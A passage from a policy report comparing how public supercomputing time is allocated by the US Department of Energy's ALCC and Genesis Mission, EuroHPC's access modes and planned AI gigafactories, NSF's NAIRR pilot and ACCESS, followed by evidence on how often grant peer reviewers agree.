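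This accountability is mostly to officials higher up in government, though. ALCC's working group meets inside the department and does not publish its reasons, and the list of winners appears to be missing, which makes it harder for the public to judge the program. A government can reasonably claim the right to set priorities for its own computers, but that claim is much stronger if people can see what it chose.

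The Genesis Mission is also good evidence that determined officials can run a very large competition quickly. The department selected the first projects eight months after the executive order and less than 12 weeks after the application deadline. In its 2026 timetable, ALCC took about 18 weeks to get from deadline to selection, though it involved far less money.

It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because nothing forced the department to hurry. ALCC looks poorly suited to a crisis because it runs once a year. A team that needed computers for a new epidemic in February would have just missed the deadline. The team could probably get discretionary time sooner. ALCC may be more useful for preparing in advance. One of its 2025 projects, led by Peter Nugent of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is calibrating a program that simulates the spread of disease.

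Haste also caused problems. In early April, officials strongly encouraged the members of a team to file linked applications, but by April 17, two weeks before the final deadline, they were urging teams to file a single application through one lead institution. They amended the call three times that month. Well-staffed universities could probably cope with these changes better than small colleges could.

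### Whether politics displaces merit

Critics of government-directed allocation worry that officials will reward whatever the current administration likes and call it a national mission. The worry has some basis, because the rules refer to "Administration priorities", which change with elections, while a fusion device or a new material can take decades to develop.

The Genesis Mission's topics show how much officials can decide before any reviewer reads a proposal. Three of the 21 are about nuclear energy, fusion or nuclear cleanup, and others cover critical minerals, data centers and underground energy resources. None is devoted to solar power, wind power or climate, although some narrower areas within the topics may touch on them. Even a completely fair reviewer might therefore have no chance to recommend an excellent climate proposal.

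These priorities can shift quickly. In 2025 ALCC gave Bruce Perry of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory time on Aurora to simulate sustainable aviation fuel. By March 2026 the department's call for Genesis applications listed the laboratory under a new name, the National Laboratory of the Rockies. A young scientist choosing a field might well notice the change, though it doesn't show that Perry's research lost support.

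Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest Genesis award gives $60 million over three years to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve reactor development time and operating costs. That is four times the top of the range the department had estimated for a large project. The department had said that the range was not strict, and Prometheus may well have been the best proposal. Still, an official who favored nuclear energy was free to make such an award, and outsiders can't check what the reviewers thought of the proposal.

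None of this proves that politics has displaced merit. Both programs use expert reviewers, and both have supported basic physics with little apparent political appeal. The critics' case is strongest on the choice of topics, which officials openly and heavily influence. There is little evidence either way about how proposals are chosen within a topic, because the department doesn't publish how often officials pass over a proposal that reviewers ranked higher. Publishing that number each year would take little effort, and Congress would learn more from it than from further assurances that the review was rigorous.

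For now, a researcher whose subject is out of favor can apply to INCITE, which has nearly twice ALCC's hours on Frontier and Aurora. This makes political direction of the remaining time much easier to accept. That protection will weaken if the department's newest machines go mainly to the Genesis Mission, and it would disappear if officials directed all the computing time open to researchers.

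## Dividing time by owner, size of request and type of user: EuroHPC

EuroHPC divides up supercomputer time before anyone ranks a proposal, on the view that no single competition suits everyone who needs it. The governments that paid for a machine divide its hours in proportion to what each contributed. EuroHPC then divides the EU's share among access modes, which are categories of call with their own size limits, review and timetable.

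One good reason to separate requests by size is that convening a panel of scientists is not worthwhile for the smallest awards, while the largest are too big to give out first come, first served. EuroHPC's smallest awards are 200 node-hours and its largest are 3 million, or 15,000 times as much.

Users also have different needs. A start-up testing a product idea may need a few GPUs this week, while a climate research group can plan a year ahead but needs a large part of a machine. If both were on one ranked list, reviewers would have to decide how much commercial promise makes up for a lack of scientific originality, which no expert in either subject could do convincingly.

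The EU set up the EuroHPC JU (Joint Undertaking) in 2018. Its governing board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating countries and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC relied on PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, to run the reviews for its first machines. PRACE had run peer-reviewed competitions for time on the continent's largest computers since 2010. EuroHPC took over the reviews at the end of 2022, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

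### Dividing each machine among its owners

According to ENCCS (2021), a Swedish center that trains supercomputer users, the EU's share of the time on a machine is proportional to its share of the funding. On the older machines, the EU's share ranges from 35% on the smaller ones to 50% on the larger ones, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

The EU also has half of JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, the first European machine to reach one exaflop. According to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), EuroHPC paid half the cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre puts the total cost at €500 million. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, reported that EuroHPC also pays half the operating costs of the larger machines and 35% for mid-range ones.

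The hosting countries allocate the rest themselves. Germany's half of JUPITER goes through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which runs its own peer review. In January 2025 the centre opened a separate competition for AI projects (Helmholtz, *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts*, 2025). Finland holds its own extreme-scale calls on LUMI. According to LUMI, the winners of the seventh call include a team led by Minna Palmroth of the University of Helsinki, which is simulating how the Earth's magnetic field interacts with the upper atmosphere. In Bulgaria, time for commercial work is split in the same ratio. Paying customers can use up to 20% of the time on Discoverer, the country's EuroHPC machine, with 7% coming from EuroHPC's share and 13% from the Bulgarian consortium's (Discoverer, 2024).

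This arrangement gives researchers in a hosting country two ways to apply for time on its machine. A German physicist can apply for either half of JUPITER, but a Maltese physicist can normally apply only for the EU's half. JUPITER's early-access program accepted 18 projects through the German route and 15 through EuroHPC's. ECMWF, an intergovernmental weather-forecasting center, was the only institution with projects in both groups.

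A single European competition would, in theory, probably choose better science, because a strong Maltese proposal could displace a weak German one. But Germany might not have spent €250 million on JUPITER without guaranteed time for its researchers. The strongest argument for dividing time by owner is that it persuades governments to buy computers together that few of them would buy alone. Joint purchase opens half of JUPITER's time to researchers in countries without a large machine, who would otherwise have no access to it.

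The governing board can also set aside a small percentage of the EU's time without a call for proposals. In October 2026 it endorsed giving time for 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital model of the planet, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

### The eight access modes

EuroHPC offers five modes of access for research and three for companies working on AI. The award sizes below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center.

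| Mode | Award | Length | Deadlines | Basis for the choice | Longest planned wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 200–2,500 node-hours | 2–3 months | monthly | technical assessment | 3 weeks |
| Development | 800–4,500 node-hours | 6–12 months | monthly | technical assessment | 3 weeks |
| Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 2 a year | technical assessment and merit review | 4 months |
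| Extreme Scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 12 months | 2 a year | technical assessment and merit review | 6 months |
| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 6 a year | technical assessment and merit review | 1 month |
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | none | technical assessment | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | none | technical assessment | 4 working days |
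| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3–12 months | 2 a month | technical assessment and industry panel | 2 weeks |

Benchmark and Development time serve roughly the same purpose as director's discretionary time in the United States. Before applying for a larger award, a team uses Benchmark time to measure how well its program scales and Development time to improve it.

Regular and Extreme Scale both serve demanding research in any field. Regular covers most of EuroHPC's machines, and its 2026 deadlines were March 30 and September 4. Extreme Scale covers only the four largest: LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER. Its autumn deadline was October 19. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* gives the spring deadline as April 27, but IT4Innovations gives May 4, so EuroHPC may have extended it.

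AI for Science accepts researchers and public bodies that use AI models. It accepts companies only for EU-funded research projects. Other companies have to use the three industrial modes, which belong to the AI Factories. EuroHPC has selected 19 of these centers, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with training and advice, mainly for start-ups and small companies.

A Playground award of 5,000 GPU-hours would run ten GPUs for three weeks. The largest Fast Lane award would run 100 GPUs for the same period, and the largest Large Scale award would run 1,000 GPUs for 100 days. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, the industrial modes are free for small and medium-sized companies, and larger companies can pay for what they use.

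### How size limits affect the number of winners

On some machines, the limits in the table nearly determine how many teams can win. IT4Innovations also lists the hours available on each machine, apparently for Regular Access. The GPU nodes of Vega, in Slovenia, had 48,060 node-hours available and a minimum award of 25,000, so only one project could fit. The GPU nodes of MareNostrum 5 had room for at most five projects, and a single project was allowed to take all the hours.

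The same list totals about 14.2 million node-hours, but only 1.6 million of these, or 11%, are on nodes with GPUs. A physicist whose program runs on ordinary processors can therefore compete for far more node-hours than one whose program needs GPUs, even though both apply to the same mode and the same reviewers may read their proposals.

The modes also leave a gap between 4,500 node-hours, where Development awards stop, and 20,000, where Regular awards start. A team that needs 10,000 for an ordinary simulation therefore has no obvious place to apply. It can try its own country's share of a machine, if the country has one. It could also request twice what it needs, but a program should not encourage teams to do that.

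The gap is also awkward for university AI researchers. EuroHPC's eight older machines had 30,324 GPUs in 7,869 nodes in October 2025, according to Wood, or nearly four per node. An AI project that needs 20,000 GPU-hours therefore needs about 5,200 node-hours, which is too many for Development and too few for AI for Science. A start-up with the same needs could use Fast Lane and get an answer in four working days.

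Companies can also get larger awards through the AI modes than scientists can. At the same ratio, the largest AI for Science award is worth roughly 350,000 GPU-hours, about a seventh of the largest Large Scale award. A university team that wants more can apply for Extreme Scale, but it may wait six months for a decision instead of two weeks. The difference is deliberate, since EuroHPC says it designed its AI modes to put start-ups and other small companies first. But it might surprise people who think of EuroHPC as a program for scientists that it serves small companies so much better when they need computing time quickly.

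### Ranking the larger requests

For Regular and Extreme Scale, EuroHPC uses a process much like INCITE's. According to Karasek's *EuroHPC JU Access Calls*, staff of the computing centers and other technical reviewers do the technical assessment, while external reviewers judge merit. Panels for each scientific domain, with their own chairs and rapporteurs, then consider the reviews.

The Access Resource Committee, which EuroHPC planned to establish in 2024 or 2025, ranks the proposals and recommends which should receive time. EuroHPC JU (2025) describes the committee's members as leading international scientists and engineers. The governing board makes the final decision. It approved a round of Regular awards in July 2026 and rounds of Extreme Scale awards in April and November. In the two American programs, managers of the computing centers make the final selection for INCITE, and officials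 make it for ALCC. EuroHPC's board also consists largely of officials, but it votes on a list that scientists have already ranked.

Reviewers use three criteria: excellence, which is the quality of the research; innovation and impact, which is what the research would change; and quality and efficiency of implementation, which is whether the team has a sound plan and would use the machine well. IT4Innovations advises applicants to tie the hours they request to scientific milestones and to explain why they chose their access mode, since a team that asks for Extreme Scale has to show that Regular would not be enough.

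Both modes have separate tracks for science, industry and public administration. A project's track depends on who employs its leader, so a hospital and a university could apply through different tracks to run the same calculations. It is unclear whether each track has its own reserved hours. If not, applicants from all three compete for the same hours, and a company still has to outscore universities to get time.

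The separation is much sharper in the Large Scale mode, where a group of industry experts judges proposals on innovation and impact, with no score for excellence. A company with a routine method and a promising product can therefore win, though a panel of scientists might never choose it. This is the clearest case of a track having different criteria as well as different competitors.

### Peer review followed by a queue

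In AI for Science, experts assess proposals on the same three criteria as in Regular Access, but only to decide whether each is good enough. EuroHPC then awards time to those that pass, in the order they arrived (EuroHPC JU, 2025), so an excellent proposal can lose to an adequate one submitted earlier.

With a queue, reviewers don't have to rank proposals of similar quality, which helps EuroHPC answer within a month. A team that misses out can also try again about two months later. But the queue favors teams that apply quickly, which often requires staff who watch for new calls and can write a proposal in a few days. A small group whose only programmer also teaches is likely to apply later, for reasons unrelated to its research.

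Some applicants may be able to skip the queue. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives priority to projects that already have EU research funding and exempts them from further evaluation, although the call provides for peer review of all proposals. Certain start-ups with awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for risky new technology, get the same treatment in the industrial modes. This spares teams from having to convince two sets of reviewers, which is a problem for researchers who depend on ALCC. It also leaves less computing time for researchers without an EU grant, however early they apply.

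Benchmark and Development use a queue without merit review, which EuroHPC JU (2025) attributes to the large number of proposals. It awards time in order of arrival until the month's quota runs out. If someone submits several proposals for one deadline, only the first has priority, and the others succeed only if there is time left. A queue seems right for such small awards, because a wrong decision misallocates at most a few thousand node-hours and an unsuccessful applicant can apply again the next month.

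### Public time in private gigafactories

The EU is now extending its rule that computing time is divided according to funding to machines that private companies will run. In January 2026 the Council of the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which lets EuroHPC help pay for AI gigafactories, very large data centers for training and running AI models. A Council note, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), gives an indicative size of more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI Factory, and a cost of €3 billion to €5 billion each.

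A consortium, which may consist mostly of companies, builds and operates the gigafactory. The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and one or more participating countries must contribute at least as much. The consortium pays the rest and all the operating costs. Each government receives time in proportion to what it paid.

If the EU paid the full 17% for a gigafactory with 100,000 chips, its share of the computing time would equal 17,000 chips running all year. Its share of the GPUs in the eight older EuroHPC machines is at most about 15,000. One gigafactory could therefore more than double the GPU time the EU could allocate before JUPITER, and its chips would probably be faster.

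The EU can promise to buy time on the machine instead of paying toward its construction, up to the same amount. The Council chose this wording to account for the cost of operating the machine while public users are on it. The same sum would therefore probably buy fewer hours than construction funding would, because under construction funding the consortium pays to run the EU's part. Either arrangement lasts at least five years. If the consortium then takes over equipment that the EU owns, it has to give the EU more time, equal in value to what the equipment is still worth.

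EuroHPC's governing board will set the detailed access conditions, within the regulation's limits. Users must come from the EU or from countries associated with certain EU programs. Access is free for public bodies, which should include public universities, and for private innovation work by small companies and scale-ups (growing companies). Other companies can use the EU's share for free if their work is part of an EU-funded research project or has a Seal of Excellence, a label for strong proposals that the EU lacked the money to fund.

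The board must also reserve computing time for EU-funded research and innovation projects, which have priority in scheduling. The regulation doesn't set the amount. University researchers with national grants have no such guarantee. They could use the machine for free, but only if there was time left.

Another provision could make that time scarce. It lets EuroHPC hold a competition for European projects to develop open frontier AI models, and give the winners free time from the EU's share. Training even one such model could use an enormous number of GPU-hours. Scientists would benefit from an open model, but those who needed the machine that year would have to wait.

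The regulation provides some protection against one group taking over. The governing board must monitor how much time each type of user receives and act if the shares are badly out of line with demand. The board also can't easily change the conditions, because the EU holds half the votes and a decision also needs the support of at least 55% of the participating EU countries, representing at least 65% of their population.

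No researcher has yet tested any of this. EuroHPC opened the competition to build gigafactories on July 30, 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026), and still has to choose the consortia.

### Whether tracks only move the argument

A skeptic could say that tracks only move the argument about who deserves computing time from the ranking of proposals to the size of each track.

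EuroHPC allows the industrial AI modes up to 30% of the EU's time and AI for Science up to 25%, which leaves at least 45% for everything else. If it applied these limits evenly to JUPITER, start-ups could receive up to 15% of the whole machine. Reviewers in the Regular mode could not claim those hours for their applicants, even if they found a better use for them.

However, the limits are ceilings, so start-ups and other companies are not guaranteed 30%. If they ask for less, EuroHPC can presumably give the remainder to others. The ceilings mainly protect traditional simulation from the rapid growth in demand for AI computing, since large AI requests might have crowded it out in a single competition.

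Dividing the time before review can also be worthwhile, because each question then goes to people with some authority to answer it. A board of governments can reasonably decide how much public computing should go to small companies, and reviewers can then compare proposals of the same kind. INCITE, by contrast, has to compare whole fields within one competition.

But to set the ceilings sensibly, the board needs to know how hard it is to win time in each mode, and the public needs the same information to judge the board's choices. EuroHPC does not seem to have published awards or oversubscription by mode for 2025 or 2026. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026) describes the calls as "highly competitive", and EuroHPC warns AI for Science applicants that demand may make parts of some machines unavailable. Neither statement shows whether an hour is harder to win in one mode than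 in another.

It is hard to tell from the published totals how EuroHPC's time is divided between large and small projects. By October 2025 EuroHPC had awarded 145,161,896 node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each, but probably very few projects received close to that amount. If 2,000 of them had received the maximum Development award, they would have received only 9 million node-hours in total, and the other 334 would have averaged over 400,000 each.

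Even good figures on demand could mislead, because applicants choose their own track. A materials scientist who uses machine learning for part of a simulation could plausibly apply to either Regular or AI for Science. EuroHPC promises an answer in one month for AI for Science and four for Regular, so the scientist has reason to emphasize the machine learning. If many people do this, requests for AI computing will rise faster than the need for it. The board might then conclude that AI deserves a larger share, even though some applicants chose that track only for the shorter wait.

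## Giving many researchers smaller awards quickly: the NAIRR pilot

INCITE, ALCC and EuroHPC's larger modes mostly choose among researchers who already know how to use a supercomputer. The NAIRR pilot tries to reach people who have very little access to computing of any kind. Its supporters see exclusion as the main problem in AI research, so they want broad access and light review.

Many academics seem to be short of computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) quotes one university researcher, "We barely have enough to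 train the smallest models."

Extra computing probably helps such people most. Another 36 GPUs would let a team with 4 try new kinds of experiments, but would make little difference to a team with 4,000. Supporters also expect a larger and more varied group of researchers to try a wider range of ideas. If each award is small, a bad choice wastes little, so there is not much reason to make applicants write 15 pages or wait half a year.

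### From a task force to a pilot

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office to form a task force on a shared national resource for AI research. Its members came from government, universities and private organizations. According to NSF, they held 11 public meetings between July 2021 and January 2023 and proposed building the resource in phases.

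The pilot borrowed many of its procedures from the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. The White House, the Department of Energy, IBM and others set up the consortium in March 2020 so that government laboratories, universities and technology companies could offer free computing to people studying the coronavirus. Researchers sent in short proposals, experts reviewed them quickly, and a separate group matched the good ones to suitable machines. The consortium supported more than 100 projects.

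It showed that public and private computer owners could jointly allocate computing time very quickly. But companies had an obvious reason to donate during a pandemic, and it was less clear whether they would keep donating to a program with no end date.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the pilot, and NSF launched it in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later but kept the pilot. His AI Action Plan recommended preparing to run it long term, and FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* notes that it remained a priority while NSF canceled hundreds of other grants.

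The pilot's research priorities changed. Its initial call (NAIRR Pilot, 2024) put safe, secure and trustworthy AI first, including research on testing AI systems and ensuring they meet safety guarantees. By January 2026 the pilot had six focus areas, listed in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). One covered interpretability, security and trust along with AI methods for scientific discovery. The others included training students and combining AI with simulations.

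### How a request becomes an award

A researcher can apply at any time with a project description of up to three pages. The research must involve AI, everyone on the team must work in the United States, and the team must make its results public. Startups and small businesses can apply if they have federal grants.

At least two reviewers read each request, in rounds held about once a month. Larger or more complicated requests can get more reviewers. There are six criteria:

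- whether the project fits the focus areas
- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon
- whether the technical approach is feasible
- whether the project needs what the pilot offers
- whether the team has relevant knowledge and experience
- whether the team has estimated its needs well and justified them

None of these covers the importance of the research, which INCITE asks its reviewers to assess first. Dahan and colleagues do warn applicants to show that their methods have scientific merit or that someone has already reviewed them. Merit therefore seems to be a minimum standard, and once a project meets it, readiness and need matter more.

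A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches the selected projects to machines. It may reduce a project's allocation or move the project to another machine, because reviewers suggested it or because the first choice is full. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants can leave the choice of machine to the committee without hurting their chances. That should help newcomers, who may not know which of two dozen different systems would suit them.

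Matching also gives providers, including private companies, a part in the decision. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to hide their proposals from companies, but anyone who wants a company's resources has to let its staff see the proposal. For this reason, applicants to the first call were told to leave out proprietary information.

The pilot notifies winners within three months, and they get access to the machine one to three weeks later. Each team then has up to 12 months to use its award, twice as long as in the first call.

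Applying to the pilot is much less work than applying to INCITE, but some barriers remain. Like ALCC, the pilot expects applicants to have research funding from elsewhere, and its criteria on readiness and experience favor people who have done similar work before.

### Start-up, classroom and partnership awards

The start-up track, new in January 2026, addresses part of this problem. A researcher submits an online form, with an optional one-page document, and gets a decision within two weeks. The award lasts up to three months and covers a single resource. Like EuroHPC's Benchmark and Development time, it lets a team test its software before making a larger request.

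Classroom awards are for university courses and short training programs. In an example from Dahan and colleagues, 150 students each use a GPU for ten hours a week for two weeks on a final project, for a total of 3,000 GPU-hours, which is tiny by INCITE's standards. The pilot expects the instructor or a teaching assistant to provide most of the technical help, so a college with nobody who knows the systems may struggle to use even a small award.

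Deep partnerships let a team work closely with a company, which sets its own topics, deadlines and terms. Microsoft, for example, offered up to $3.5 million in credits on its Azure cloud service for work on large scientific problems such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. For some of its large GPU machines, Microsoft said it would prefer projects that could start immediately and use the GPUs fully. This preference favors experienced teams, although the pilot is mainly meant to help other researchers.

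### More review for bigger requests: ACCESS

NSF also runs ACCESS, an older and broader program that allocates time on computers at American universities and research centers for all kinds of research. Most of its awards are credits, which researchers exchange for computer time at a rate that depends on the machine. A team can therefore win an award before choosing a machine, and can switch to another if its needs change.

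ACCESS has four tiers, and larger requests require more paperwork. The table compares these tiers with the pilot's two main research tracks, using ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* and the January 2026 guidance from Dahan and colleagues.

| Route | Main document | Review |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | online form, optional page | decision within two weeks |
| NAIRR research | up to three pages | two or more reviewers, about monthly |
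| ACCESS Explore | short summary | no panel |
| ACCESS Discover | one page | no panel |
| ACCESS Accelerate | three pages | panel |
| ACCESS Maximize | up to ten pages, plus up to five on performance and cost | panel meeting twice a year |

ACCESS requires teams that want a very large amount of computing time, but not beginners, to provide measurements of how their programs perform. This seems like a better design than a single short form for everyone. The NAIRR pilot had no upper limit on requests in 2024, so a team could in principle have asked for a million GPU-hours in three pages.

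ACCESS also avoids reviewing the same science twice. If an applicant for a Maximize award already has a grant that experts have reviewed, the panel accepts that judgment and assesses only the computing plan. Applicants without such a grant can still compete, but the panel also assesses their science. All Maximize applicants must describe the other computers they could use and explain why those are not enough, so the panel can favor people who have no alternative.

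The two programs also share some machines. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in 2024 that many of the pilot's computers were already near capacity with other research. The pilot added no hours on the shared machines, so some of the time it gives to AI projects might otherwise have gone to a chemist or an astronomer through ACCESS.

### Who the pilot has reached

The pilot has grown quickly. In its first year it supported over 250 research projects and made 22 classroom awards, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. By September 2026, NSF had counted more than 800 research projects. Allen and Taufer count about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, over two and a half years. By comparison, INCITE made about 230 awards in its last three rounds, and many were renewals.

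The pilot's rejection rate is much harder to determine. Antypas reported that the first open call drew more than 150 requests, and NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024. If all 35 came from that call, fewer than a quarter of the requests succeeded in the first round of awards. That would be a lower success rate than INCITE's, which was 46% for new proposals for 2026. But the pilot had just started and has since added resources, so its rate may be very different now.

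NSF doesn't appear to have published an acceptance rate for any later round, or the number of hours that applicants requested. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how oversubscribed the pilot is, and a count of 800 supported projects is hard to interpret without knowing whether 1,000 or 5,000 applied. The number of applicants turned away is probably the most useful figure the program could report, because its purpose is to reduce exclusion.

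A presence in every state also doesn't show that less wealthy institutions get much of the computing time. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at R1 universities, the category with the most research activity, made up about 71% of the users of ACCESS and similar national resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Most of that period predates ACCESS, which began in 2022, but its predecessor also gave beginners small awards through a simple application. This suggests that easy applications don't broaden access very much by themselves. People also need to hear about the program, have time free from teaching, and know someone who can help when the software doesn't work.

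Researchers may still face obstacles after winning an award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI, including the NAIRR pilot. For eight or nine of them, the terms didn't make it clear that a winner could start the intended work without further action by the university. Lavinda had won a free 25-seat workspace through one such program and asked a university's technology office whether the team could use it. After 18 days, the office had given no real answer. This is one case with a fairly short wait, and the award came from an AI provider's own program, but a small college with no process for approving such tools could easily delay a NAIRR award in the same way.

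### Relying on donated computing

The pilot depends heavily on donations from companies. By mid-2025 NSF had invested $30 million and companies were contributing $80 million a year in kind, according to UIDP, an association that connects universities with industry. The $80 million may overstate what the donations cost the companies, since a cloud company can value its credits at full price while giving away time on machines that would otherwise sit idle.

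According to NSF's list of partner pledges, NVIDIA offered $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service. Microsoft offered $20 million in Azure credits, and Amazon promised credits for at least 20 projects. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) describes the company's gift of one million hours on NVIDIA's H100, a powerful AI chip.

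In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed three of the six cloud options, NVIDIA DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, as "on pause". New applicants could apply only for Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners. The paused companies may have given everything they had promised, or they may have been deciding whether to give more. A government can also cut a program that runs on its own computers, but it keeps the computers.

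Some donors limit how their gifts are used. Anthropic, for example, offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. Donated computing can also cost the government money. NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to help researchers use NVIDIA's service, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*.

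The gifts are still worth having, because they gave researchers access to newer chips and commercial AI models that NSF might have taken years to buy. But students can't easily plan a PhD around a resource that might be paused next spring, and this is a more serious problem for a program meant to serve the people with the fewest alternatives than for most.

### The operations center and Congress

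The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026)). NSF kept it going and on September 1 announced an operations center to make it permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and NSF is providing $35 million over five years (UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026)).

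The center will build a single website for applications, help users, coordinate the providers and collect feedback from researchers. It will add little computing capacity. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), prohibits using the money to buy or run the main computers, or to hold competitions to choose new ones. The center's $7 million a year would also have been too little to buy many.

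The existing teams continue to review requests for now, and the center has 12 months to propose how it will handle allocations and user support. Any handover should be complete within 24 months, or around September 2028. The center must also develop measures of success. NSF's suggestions include the number of students and researchers served, geographic reach and, later on, patents and start-ups, but not an acceptance rate.

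Congress has not authorized a full program. The CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law, passed the House science committee 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026 (LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025)). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version in April. Neither chamber appears to have held a full vote by early December, and if the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

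Even if the bill passes, it may not bring any money. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that if Congress created the program without funding it, NSF would have to take the money from the rest of its budget. The association thought private donations were unlikely to fill the gap, and asked whether it would be wise to run the program on those terms. For now, NSF pays for the operations center out of its ordinary budget, so the center already competes with other research for money.

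### How far small awards can go

Critics can reasonably object that spreading computing among hundreds of teams leaves nobody with enough for large-scale AI research. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated in 2024 that the pilot's original machines together had the power of about 5,000 H100s. It put the total computing allocated to AI projects at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the hardware always ran at full speed. That was probably enough to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

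Most of this capacity soon disappeared because the Summit supercomputer, which supplied 87.5% of it, was in its last year of operation. Summit was the pilot's main system for very large projects, since it accepted only those that needed at least a fifth of the machine. The remaining systems had the computing power of roughly 600 H100s.

NSF's computing centers have since added newer machines. Those that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 have 1,360 H100-class GPUs in total. If all of them trained a single model for a year at a fairly realistic 40% of full speed, they would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By CSET's figures, that is around 60% of what was needed to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that pace has continued, the amount used has grown nearly fiftyfold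 since CSET updated its estimate in August 2024.

The critics are right that the pilot can't support research at the frontier. It has too little computing in total, and larger awards wouldn't solve this. Even if one team had every H100 on the list for a year, it could not train a leading model, and no one else could use those machines during that time.

Smaller awards look like a good use of the computing the pilot has. Voltage Park's million GPU-hours could probably train one model like Meta's Llama 2-70B, also from 2023. The pilot could instead give 100 teams 10,000 hours each, enough for each to run eight H100s for about seven weeks. With that, a team can adapt an existing open model to a new task, test it for dangerous abilities or study how it works inside. People would probably learn more from a hundred such projects than from recreating an old model.

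The objection is stronger for mid-sized projects. A team that wants to build a large AI model of turbulence or new materials may need hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours on one machine, which a collection of small awards can't replace. The pilot leaves some room for such work. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, pledged 100,000 GPU-hours for a shared effort to train a foundation model for science, and Microsoft's partnership credits could support a few large projects. But most teams with these needs would be better off applying to INCITE.

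Small awards also can't help much with research that depends on the most advanced models. A researcher studying whether a leading model deceives its users needs access to that model more than a large number of GPUs. The pilot offers limited access to such models. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, to be shared among everyone who wins credits through the pilot.

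## Does expert review pick better projects than the alternatives?

INCITE, ALCC, EuroHPC and the NAIRR pilot use different criteria to decide who gets computing time, but all four depend on experts being able to tell better proposals from worse ones. If experts can do this, two groups of reviewers who read the same proposals should mostly prefer the same ones, and those proposals should lead to better research. Most of the evidence on both points comes from studies of research grants, because very few people have studied how reviewers judge proposals for computing time.

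### How often reviewers agree

The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications and not from who read them. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as good. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found averages of 0.50 to 0.65. Consistent differences in how harshly reviewers scored explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

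A single reviewer is much less reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 from other studies, and calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. INCITE assigns three reviewers to each proposal. By the same formula, their average score would have a reliability of about 0.38 to 0.64 before the panel meets.

Discussing proposals as a panel helps less than one might expect. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 grant proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In another experiment, modeled on panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), discussion raised agreement within each panel but lowered it between panels. Members apparently persuaded others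 on their own panel, but different panels settled on different views.
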